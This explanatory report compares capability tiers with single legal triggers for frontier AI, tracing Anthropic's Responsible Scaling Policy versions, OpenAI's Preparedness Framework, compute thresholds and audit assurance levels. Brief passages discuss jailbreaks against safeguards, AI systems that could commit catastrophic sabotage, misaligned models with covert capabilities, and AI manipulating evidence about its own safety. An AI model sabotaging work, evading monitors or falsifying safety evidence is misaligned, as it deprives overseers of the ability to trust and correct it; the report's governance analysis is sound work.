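# Capability tiers with rising assurance standards compared with a single legal trigger for frontier AI

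## What are capability tiers, assurance standards and legal triggers?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Such models might help people build biological weapons or break into computer networks, so companies and governments have written rules about what a developer must do before it trains or releases one. These rules take two basic forms. A system of capability tiers sets several levels of dangerous ability, and each higher level calls for stronger precautions, stronger proof that the precautions work, or both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all created such systems. A single legal trigger sets one threshold, and a developer that crosses it takes on a whole set of duties that do not apply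 below it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws closer to this second form.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) modelled its capability tiers, called AI Safety Levels, loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous biological materials. The company noted that the analogy fails in one respect, because the top biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the upper AI levels described systems that nobody had yet built. Other companies followed, and by December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which used capability thresholds.

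### If-then commitments and where they draw the line

Capability tiers and a single legal trigger both use if-then rules. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky's example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. It may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not keep the model.

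The attraction is partly political. Someone who expects such a model next year and someone who thinks one will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing unless such a model appears.

A capability threshold, the "if" half of a ladder, is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a rule requires something new. A tier is the band between two adjacent thresholds. Thresholds often describe uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Nobody can test a weapons threshold directly, because the experiment would end with a released weapon, so developers use stand-ins. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks on a harmless organism that poses similar practical difficulties. More often, at least when Karnofsky was writing, they gave the model quick question-and-answer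 tests that were deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these tests is unlikely to manage the real task, so developers usually rule out a capability this way, by showing with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model can do the real task. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the "then" half takes effect when tests suggest the model is close to the dangerous capability, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

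Legislators have tended to base thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and US Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists both alongside companies' capability thresholds. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists its advantages: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before training a model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. Brundage and colleagues add that such proxies, including revenue and spending, are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

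A fixed compute threshold has serious drawbacks. It quickly becomes outdated as algorithms improve, and it takes no account of how widely people use the model. Developers can also move computation from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many attempts. The second model would fall below both the European and the American thresholds, and no existing compute regime attaches a duty to the computation it does during use. *The California Report* concludes that training compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an inexpensive initial filter for identifying developers who deserve closer scrutiny. That seems right, so regulators should expect a compute trigger to help them decide whom to question,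 but not to measure how dangerous a model is.

A single trigger is any one threshold that brings a developer or model under a whole set of duties at once, called its duty bundle. The threshold does not have to be based on compute. By this definition, a single trigger is also an if-then commitment, with one condition and many duties that follow from it.

### Safeguards, evidence and approval

"Stricter requirements" can mean stronger safeguards, lower residual risk or greater assurance. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as blocking questions about weapons, monitoring users or protecting the model's weights from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that this risk is acceptably low, and an assurance standard sets how strong the evidence and review must be before a model may proceed. One demanding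 way to meet such a standard is a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. To turn test scores into a safety case, someone must explain why those scores show that the risk is acceptable with these particular safeguards and users.

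Safeguards and assurance can easily vary independently. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company could also have good safeguards and almost no evidence for them. So a system of tiers can raise the safeguards, the evidence, or the standing of whoever must approve, and it can raise one of these with little change in the others.

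G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, mostly strengthens safeguards from one level to the next. According to Bengio and colleagues, the lowest of its four levels has basic protections and may allow open release, the next adds real-time monitoring and prompt filtering, and the upper two add encryption, access controls that need several people, and finally maximum security. Anthropic's 2023 policy also listed protections for each level, but it required stronger evidence at higher levels too. Anthropic distinguished between promising to carry out red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, and showing that the experts had failed to get anything catastrophic out of it. Both involve the same exercise, but the second sets a far higher standard of proof.

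Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly requires more evidence as a model becomes more capable. A model that reaches none of its thresholds counts as an acceptable risk with no further evidence. A model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level, where misuse or misalignment could cause significant but not severe harm, needs a residual risk assessment. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level, where the harm could be severe, needs a safety case as well. At every level, the approver is "the appropriate governance function" inside the company. The safeguards vary somewhat by level, because the framework recommends a minimum level of security for the model weights at each Critical level, but the company chooses the deployment safeguards case by case.

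Brundage and colleagues propose a purer version, in which only the evidence rises. Their four AI Assurance Levels grade how far outsiders can trust an audit:

- At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system from outside and take most of the company's statements at face value. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
- At the next level they work for months, interview staff, read internal records and reproduce a sample of the company's own tests, for perhaps $1 million or more.
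- The third level means engagements of several years with full access to every model.
- The fourth adds continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception.

In January 2026 the top two levels were not yet feasible. None of the four levels specifies how safe a company has to be. Brundage and colleagues separate the standards an auditor checks against from how much confidence the audit provides. This distinction is worth keeping because a rule that requires "more assurance" may not require any additional safety measures.

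Tiers can also differ mainly in who must give approval. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA, the chip maker, scores its AI products from 1 to 5 on what they can do, where customers will use them and how autonomously they act. The highest of these scores becomes the product's overall score. At 1 and 2, engineers record their evaluation results. At 3, they also document their mitigations, subject to periodic review. A 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit leader, while a 5 requires the same kind of assessment and approval from an independent committee. Engineering teams choose their own controls at every score, because NVIDIA considers it infeasible to prescribe fixed ones across so many products. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models in August 2025 and would score any such model a 5 unless it restricted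 the model's use, so the scale does little to distinguish one frontier model from another.

### One model under two rules

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. Sixty volunteers with basic biology training then attempt a laboratory procedure on a harmless organism. Thirty of them may consult Heron and thirty have only a search engine and textbooks. Twelve of the volunteers with Heron succeed, against six of those without it. That is 40% against 20%, or 20 percentage points of uplift. (Heron, its trial and both of the rules below are invented.)

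Under a ladder, the company looks up the result.

| Tier | Uplift in the trial | Safeguards | Evidence | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10 points | Training to refuse harmful requests | Test results on file | Product team |
| 2 | 10 to 40 points | Live filters on biology questions; weights secured against criminal groups | Residual risk assessment | Head of safety |
| 3 | Above 40 points | Vetted users only; weights secured against states | Safety case with outside review | Board |

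Heron lands in tier 2. The company wrote that row before it ran the trial and before it knew how burdensome the row's requirements would be, mainly so that managers in a hurry to release would, on paper, have nothing to negotiate. But the placement is only as reliable as the trial. With thirty people in each group, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −3 to +43 points, which spans all three tiers.

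Under a law with a single threshold of 10^26 training operations, all of the law's duties would apply to Heron, because it exceeds the threshold. The company would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. The biology trial would not affect whether the law applies, but would later serve as evidence in the company's account of how it manages the risk. The company might install the filters from tier 2. It might instead argue that it does not need them because it sells only to vetted laboratories, or that 20 points on a harmless organism is far from a catastrophe. If it had trained Heron with 9 × 10^25 operations and got the same trial result, it would have had no duties under this law.

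Real rules usually combine tiers with a single trigger. California's Senate Bill 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework that covers how it defines its own capability thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories define "systemic risk tiers". In both cases, developers covered by a single legal trigger can set their own tiers.

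### What the threshold settles and what it leaves open

It is therefore more useful to compare these designs by what the threshold settles, what it leaves open to argument, and who judges the argument than by how many levels they have. Heron's tiers settle the list of safeguards, but the head of safety must still decide whether the filters work and whether the trial measured the right thing. The single-threshold law settles only that the company must explain its practices, and leaves almost everything else to that explanation.

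Capability tiers can leave as much undecided as a single trigger. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's Critical levels, the framework requires a safety case. Whether the risk is acceptable then depends on how well the safeguards resist attack, how wide the release is, what other public models already offer and how often people have attempted misuse. The framework doesn't assign weights to these factors. In this respect it is closer to a single trigger than to Anthropic's 2023 table of levels and measures.

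People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that its pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That was a sensible way to treat a doubtful case, but it required a judgement about evidence that the written threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

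Under the company frameworks, the company usually judges whether it has met its own standards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, supports the new Tracked levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The top score in NVIDIA's framework calls for an independent committee, but the example Simkin and colleagues give is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism anywhere for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A law can give that decision to a regulator or an outside auditor, but a single trigger does not do so by itself. If developers only have to publish a plan and follow it, they still judge whether the plan is good enough, unless the law lets someone else reject it.

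## How did Anthropic's AI Safety Levels work, and why were the higher ones dropped?

Anthropic published the first system of capability tiers for frontier AI in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times. Its models started at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), and the company moved up once, to ASL-3, in May 2025. It never fully defined ASL-4. In February 2026 it stopped using levels to set requirements for future models. It now recommends that developers argue, for each threshold, that their models are safe against particular kinds of attacker.

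### Levels with listed controls

In version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) was both a class of models and the controls those models needed. Anthropic defined ASL-2 for the models it already had and ASL-3 for the next level of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It admitted that it would have to start acting on parts of the policy before it could reasonably specify the rest.

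The levels constrained Anthropic because it also promised to pause scaling (making its models more capable) or delay releasing them whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the level they had reached. Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

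Anthropic's testing rules called for testing models every three months, using 1% of compute to draw out their full abilities, and aiming for a sixfold margin of further scaling between a model that passed and a dangerous one. Within a year the company had fallen short of several of these standards. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, and that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, which seems fair for a three-day delay. The failure to establish the margin was more serious, because Anthropic's methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from danger.

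### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and used it only for groups of safeguards. Each capability threshold specified which groups it required, so a model could need some ASL-3 safeguards without needing them all. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which kept this structure, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would need ASL-3 security for its weights, but not the ASL-3 protections against misuse by customers. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need both.

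Anthropic also gave up fixed tests. It now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below every threshold. The work began when a model had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would improve it, or when six months of smaller improvements had accumulated. Staff then had to do four things:

- Map the most likely and serious ways to cause harm with the model, and make a compelling case that they had not left out any substantial one.
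- Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
- Show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, even from a version of the model without its training to refuse.
- Forecast informally whether the results would still hold at the next round of tests.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the case succeeded. If it failed, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, since an inconclusive test now led to stricter safeguards.

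Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be overly conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Both points are plausible. But the change meant that outsiders could no longer compare a test score with a published pass mark, and instead had to assess an argument that two executives had already accepted.

### The promise to define the next level

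In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic added thresholds above those that required ASL-3. One covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and another covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level before reaching it, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

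The reasoning follows from the change of October 2024. A model can improve at biology without improving equally at AI research, and the two dangers call for different protections, so there may be no single point at which a whole model reaches "level 4". That is a reason to define the next safeguards separately for each threshold, but the policy left them undefined. For the new weapons threshold, it recorded only that Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 standards and planned to describe them later. For accelerated AI progress, it required at least ASL-4 security, which meant protecting the model's weights from theft by states, but did not explain how to achieve this.

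Anthropic activated ASL-3 about seven weeks after dropping the promise. A freelance journalist argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest commitments. Anthropic's web page listing the policy's versions did not highlight the change, but it linked to a marked-up copy that discussed it.

### The one climb: ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

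Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. It had begun preparing them earlier, when its most recent model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Sonnet 3.7 did not need the protections, but the company believed that its next models were increasingly likely to need them.

ASL-2, the baseline until then, included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. The much more demanding ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to use several layers of defence, fix breaches quickly, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was working. Anthropic also needed red-teaming results showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that made them much more dangerous than other available tools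 did. If it gave trusted users a less restricted model, it had to show that other controls provided the same assurance. The policy did not specify a number of hours for red-teaming or a pass mark, because a sensible pass mark would depend on how well Anthropic could monitor the model and respond to breaches.

To meet this standard, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check text for dangerous content. Some block it in real time, and more powerful ones search afterwards for jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The company worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking.

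The policy defined its security standard mainly by which attackers Anthropic had to keep out. The company had to be highly protected against activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not have to withstand states that specifically targeted it, or the ten or so private groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected the standard to require the work of roughly 5–10% of its employees. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes one measure, a limit on outbound network traffic. Because a large model's weights take up a great deal of data, such a limit makes copying them all slow.

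Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The company argued that ASL-3 was mainly meant to address the risk of large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, but it is uncomfortable that the company made it just before it had to meet the standard.

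When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required the standard. Its policy also required the activation, though people often describe it as a voluntary precaution. Since October 2024, a model that Anthropic could not safely place below a threshold had counted as above it, and Anthropic concluded that the evidence on Opus 4 was not good enough to rule the danger out.

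The policy also covered what would happen if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic could use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a topic or switching to a weaker model for it. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any comparable or stronger model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely, and it did not need them for Opus 4 because it had prepared early.

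Anthropic describes its move to ASL-3 as a success, saying that the policy pushed it to build more accurate classifiers and that the cost was reasonable. This is fairly good evidence that a tier can lead a company to build safeguards sooner, at least when the company has described the tier in detail and can afford to meet it.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Neither condition held for the higher levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that this ability was becoming hard to rule out without assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that extended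 this kind of report to all its main risks and no longer specified higher levels.

Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping the higher levels. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the higher levels might need safeguards that no company could build alone. As an example, it cited the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. RAND considers SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

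The impossibility of SL5 in the RAND example does not show that the old ASL-4 security standard was out of reach. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies and match ASL-4 to SL4, one level below SL5. SL5 is more relevant to the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, where Anthropic had expected that it might need more than ASL-4. Anthropic may well be right, though, that ASL-4 would have been very costly.

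Ambiguity on its own does not explain the rewrite either, because Anthropic had already dealt with it in May 2025 through its rule for doubtful cases. That rule becomes much harder to follow when the next safeguards are too costly or do not exist, because the company would then have to stop over a doubt, perhaps for years, while its competitors carried on. Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. An ambiguous test makes that incentive more dangerous, because a company can more easily persuade itself that a model is below the threshold.

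Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways it could easily meet, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued mainly that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

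### Thresholds, company plans and recommendations

The result is a table with three columns. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds, shortened here:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, by using the product or stealing the weights |
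| The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same holds for well-resourced, well-staffed attackers, which probably means security of about SL4 |
| People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results later | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | The AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
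| AI automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development, systematic alignment tests, better in-house red-teaming, and reports with outside review | Neither users backed by leading states nor insiders with full access will gain significant help in causing catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

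At every threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" for safety. The thresholds differ mainly in whom the argument must cover. For known weapons, it must cover an individual or a small team. For new weapons, it must cover a team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. For automated research, it must also cover states and the developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

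The standard of evidence also rises. When sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible, the safety argument can be fairly simple and rest on what the system cannot do. Once AI does much of a company's research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards at that point, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

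Anthropic's plans for itself tighten much less from one threshold to the next than its recommendations for the industry. For both weapons thresholds, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it recommends that the industry move from stopping small teams to stopping well-funded programmes. The difference between the plans and the recommendations roughly shows what Anthropic will not promise to do alone. It expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

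Anthropic now uses the term "ASL" only for protections that already exist. It found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models. The two weapons thresholds are still tiered, however, and the company says it might make sense to add earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds below the one for automated research.

Many of Anthropic's own plans come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal, unlike ASL-4, was specific enough that Anthropic could fail to meet it. It was to find more serious jailbreaks in-house than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and met it in October with an automated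 system.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic created Risk Reports to present the strong arguments. It publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already reported on. Each report describes the threats, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own recommendations for that threshold, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

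Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is structured as a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Smaller claims support some of these, and the report discusses the argument's limitations. It also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

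The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Anthropic may also decide to go ahead largely because its models add little to the risk other companies already create, but then the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees aspects of the company, must approve as well.

Outside review is compulsory in two situations. The first is when the Trust asks for one, which it has been able to do since April 2026. The second is when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive a nearly complete text, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and have 30 days to publish their comments. They can criticise the redactions and the reasoning but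 cannot block a model. Williams and Freund call the conditions for review narrow and conclude that Anthropic will largely be assessing itself.

Anthropic has gone further than the minimum. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, even though the company had not then designated any model as crossing that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review was a real check on the company's reasoning, but readers could not follow all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

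On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the automated-research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models, and said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. This leaves a gap in the rule on outside review, because the company can meet the threshold through a forecast of its overall progress but has to commission a review only if a report covers a model above the threshold. A strict reader could argue that no such model exists yet. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

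### Competitors and the end of the pause commitment

Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The promise was never quite unconditional. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, pointed to this kind of language but conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

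Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it might relax if competitors were careless, and it now starts with more modest ones that it will strengthen if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

The current policy spells this out in three commitments:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as long as necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
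- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

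None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait in a close race where even one competitor with a highly capable model has weak safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for that situation. The commitments to delay also depend on Anthropic knowing a good deal about other companies' unreleased models, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause, and in November it did. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for AI legislation. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as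 its current policy. Under that policy, the company can decide when to end the pause unless one of the competitor commitments applies.

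## What do OpenAI's High and Critical levels require?

OpenAI still sets requirements by fixed capability levels, and in September 2026 it released a model that it had placed at the highest level. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI described the High safeguards in some detail but left the Critical ones for later. When it found in August that a model called Astra might be Critical, it had to work out much of its response within weeks.

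### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. It covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In each area a model received one score without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that score was high or lower.

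This gave the company a stated target for residual risk but a poor way to measure it. OpenAI planned to get the second score by rerunning the same tests with the model's safeguards on. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on tests that ask them, but that reveals little about what a user could get out of it with a jailbreak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the method "totally inadequate" for this reason.

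The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April 2025, has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI removed the lower two because they had played no part in how the framework worked in practice. It also shortened the list of areas it tracks, and now includes a capability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these criteria, but persuasion did not. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to a list of research topics that have no High or Critical thresholds.

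OpenAI also stopped scoring models with their safeguards on. High and Critical now describe what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and OpenAI decides separately whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, calls this a large retreat from the 2023 commitments, though it concedes that under both versions OpenAI could release a dangerous model once it had good enough safeguards. The bigger loss is probably that the scale no longer sets how far the risk has to fall before release, whereas in 2023 a critical model had to come down two levels.

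### The two thresholds in each area

OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. The definitions below are shortened versions of OpenAI's.

| Area | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person | Security for the model; protection against misuse before external release |
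| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without a person; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a goal | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
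| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Security for the model |

The Critical level has the same requirement in all three areas. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 the company had no Critical models, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

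Some of these thresholds are hard to apply. The AI Lab Watch commentary points out that the High threshold for biology could mean helping every novice or one in ten thousand. OpenAI could apply the second test for Critical self-improvement only in hindsight. If a generation takes four weeks, as in OpenAI's own example, three generations will have passed in the roughly three months needed to confirm the pace. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes this calculation and concludes that the warning would come far too late, although the company could still act on the other test.

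In 2025 OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2023 version required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", and the 2025 version reduced this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The same commentary understates this change when it describes the cybersecurity thresholds as reworded but essentially unchanged. Hardly any model could meet the 2023 wording, but Astra met the 2025 wording about sixteen months after OpenAI wrote it.

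### Who decides whether the safeguards are enough

OpenAI begins with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. It can follow these tests with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then weighs all the evidence and is not bound by the scores.

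If the group decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it examines a second report, on the safeguards. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and choose how to measure whether a safeguard works and what result is good enough. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

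OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Those requirements are mostly procedural. OpenAI must produce a report, set a measure for each safeguard and assess the remaining risk, but the published framework sets no general limit on that risk. The AI Lab Watch commentary objects that sufficiently minimizing risk would be both necessary and sufficient for safety at any dangerous level of capability, so the phrase doesn't distinguish one level from another.

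OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and OpenAI does not attach these fairly strict conditions to that.

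### High as a precaution

OpenAI first applied its High level when it was unsure whether a model had reached the threshold. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and described the protections it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, and treated it as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

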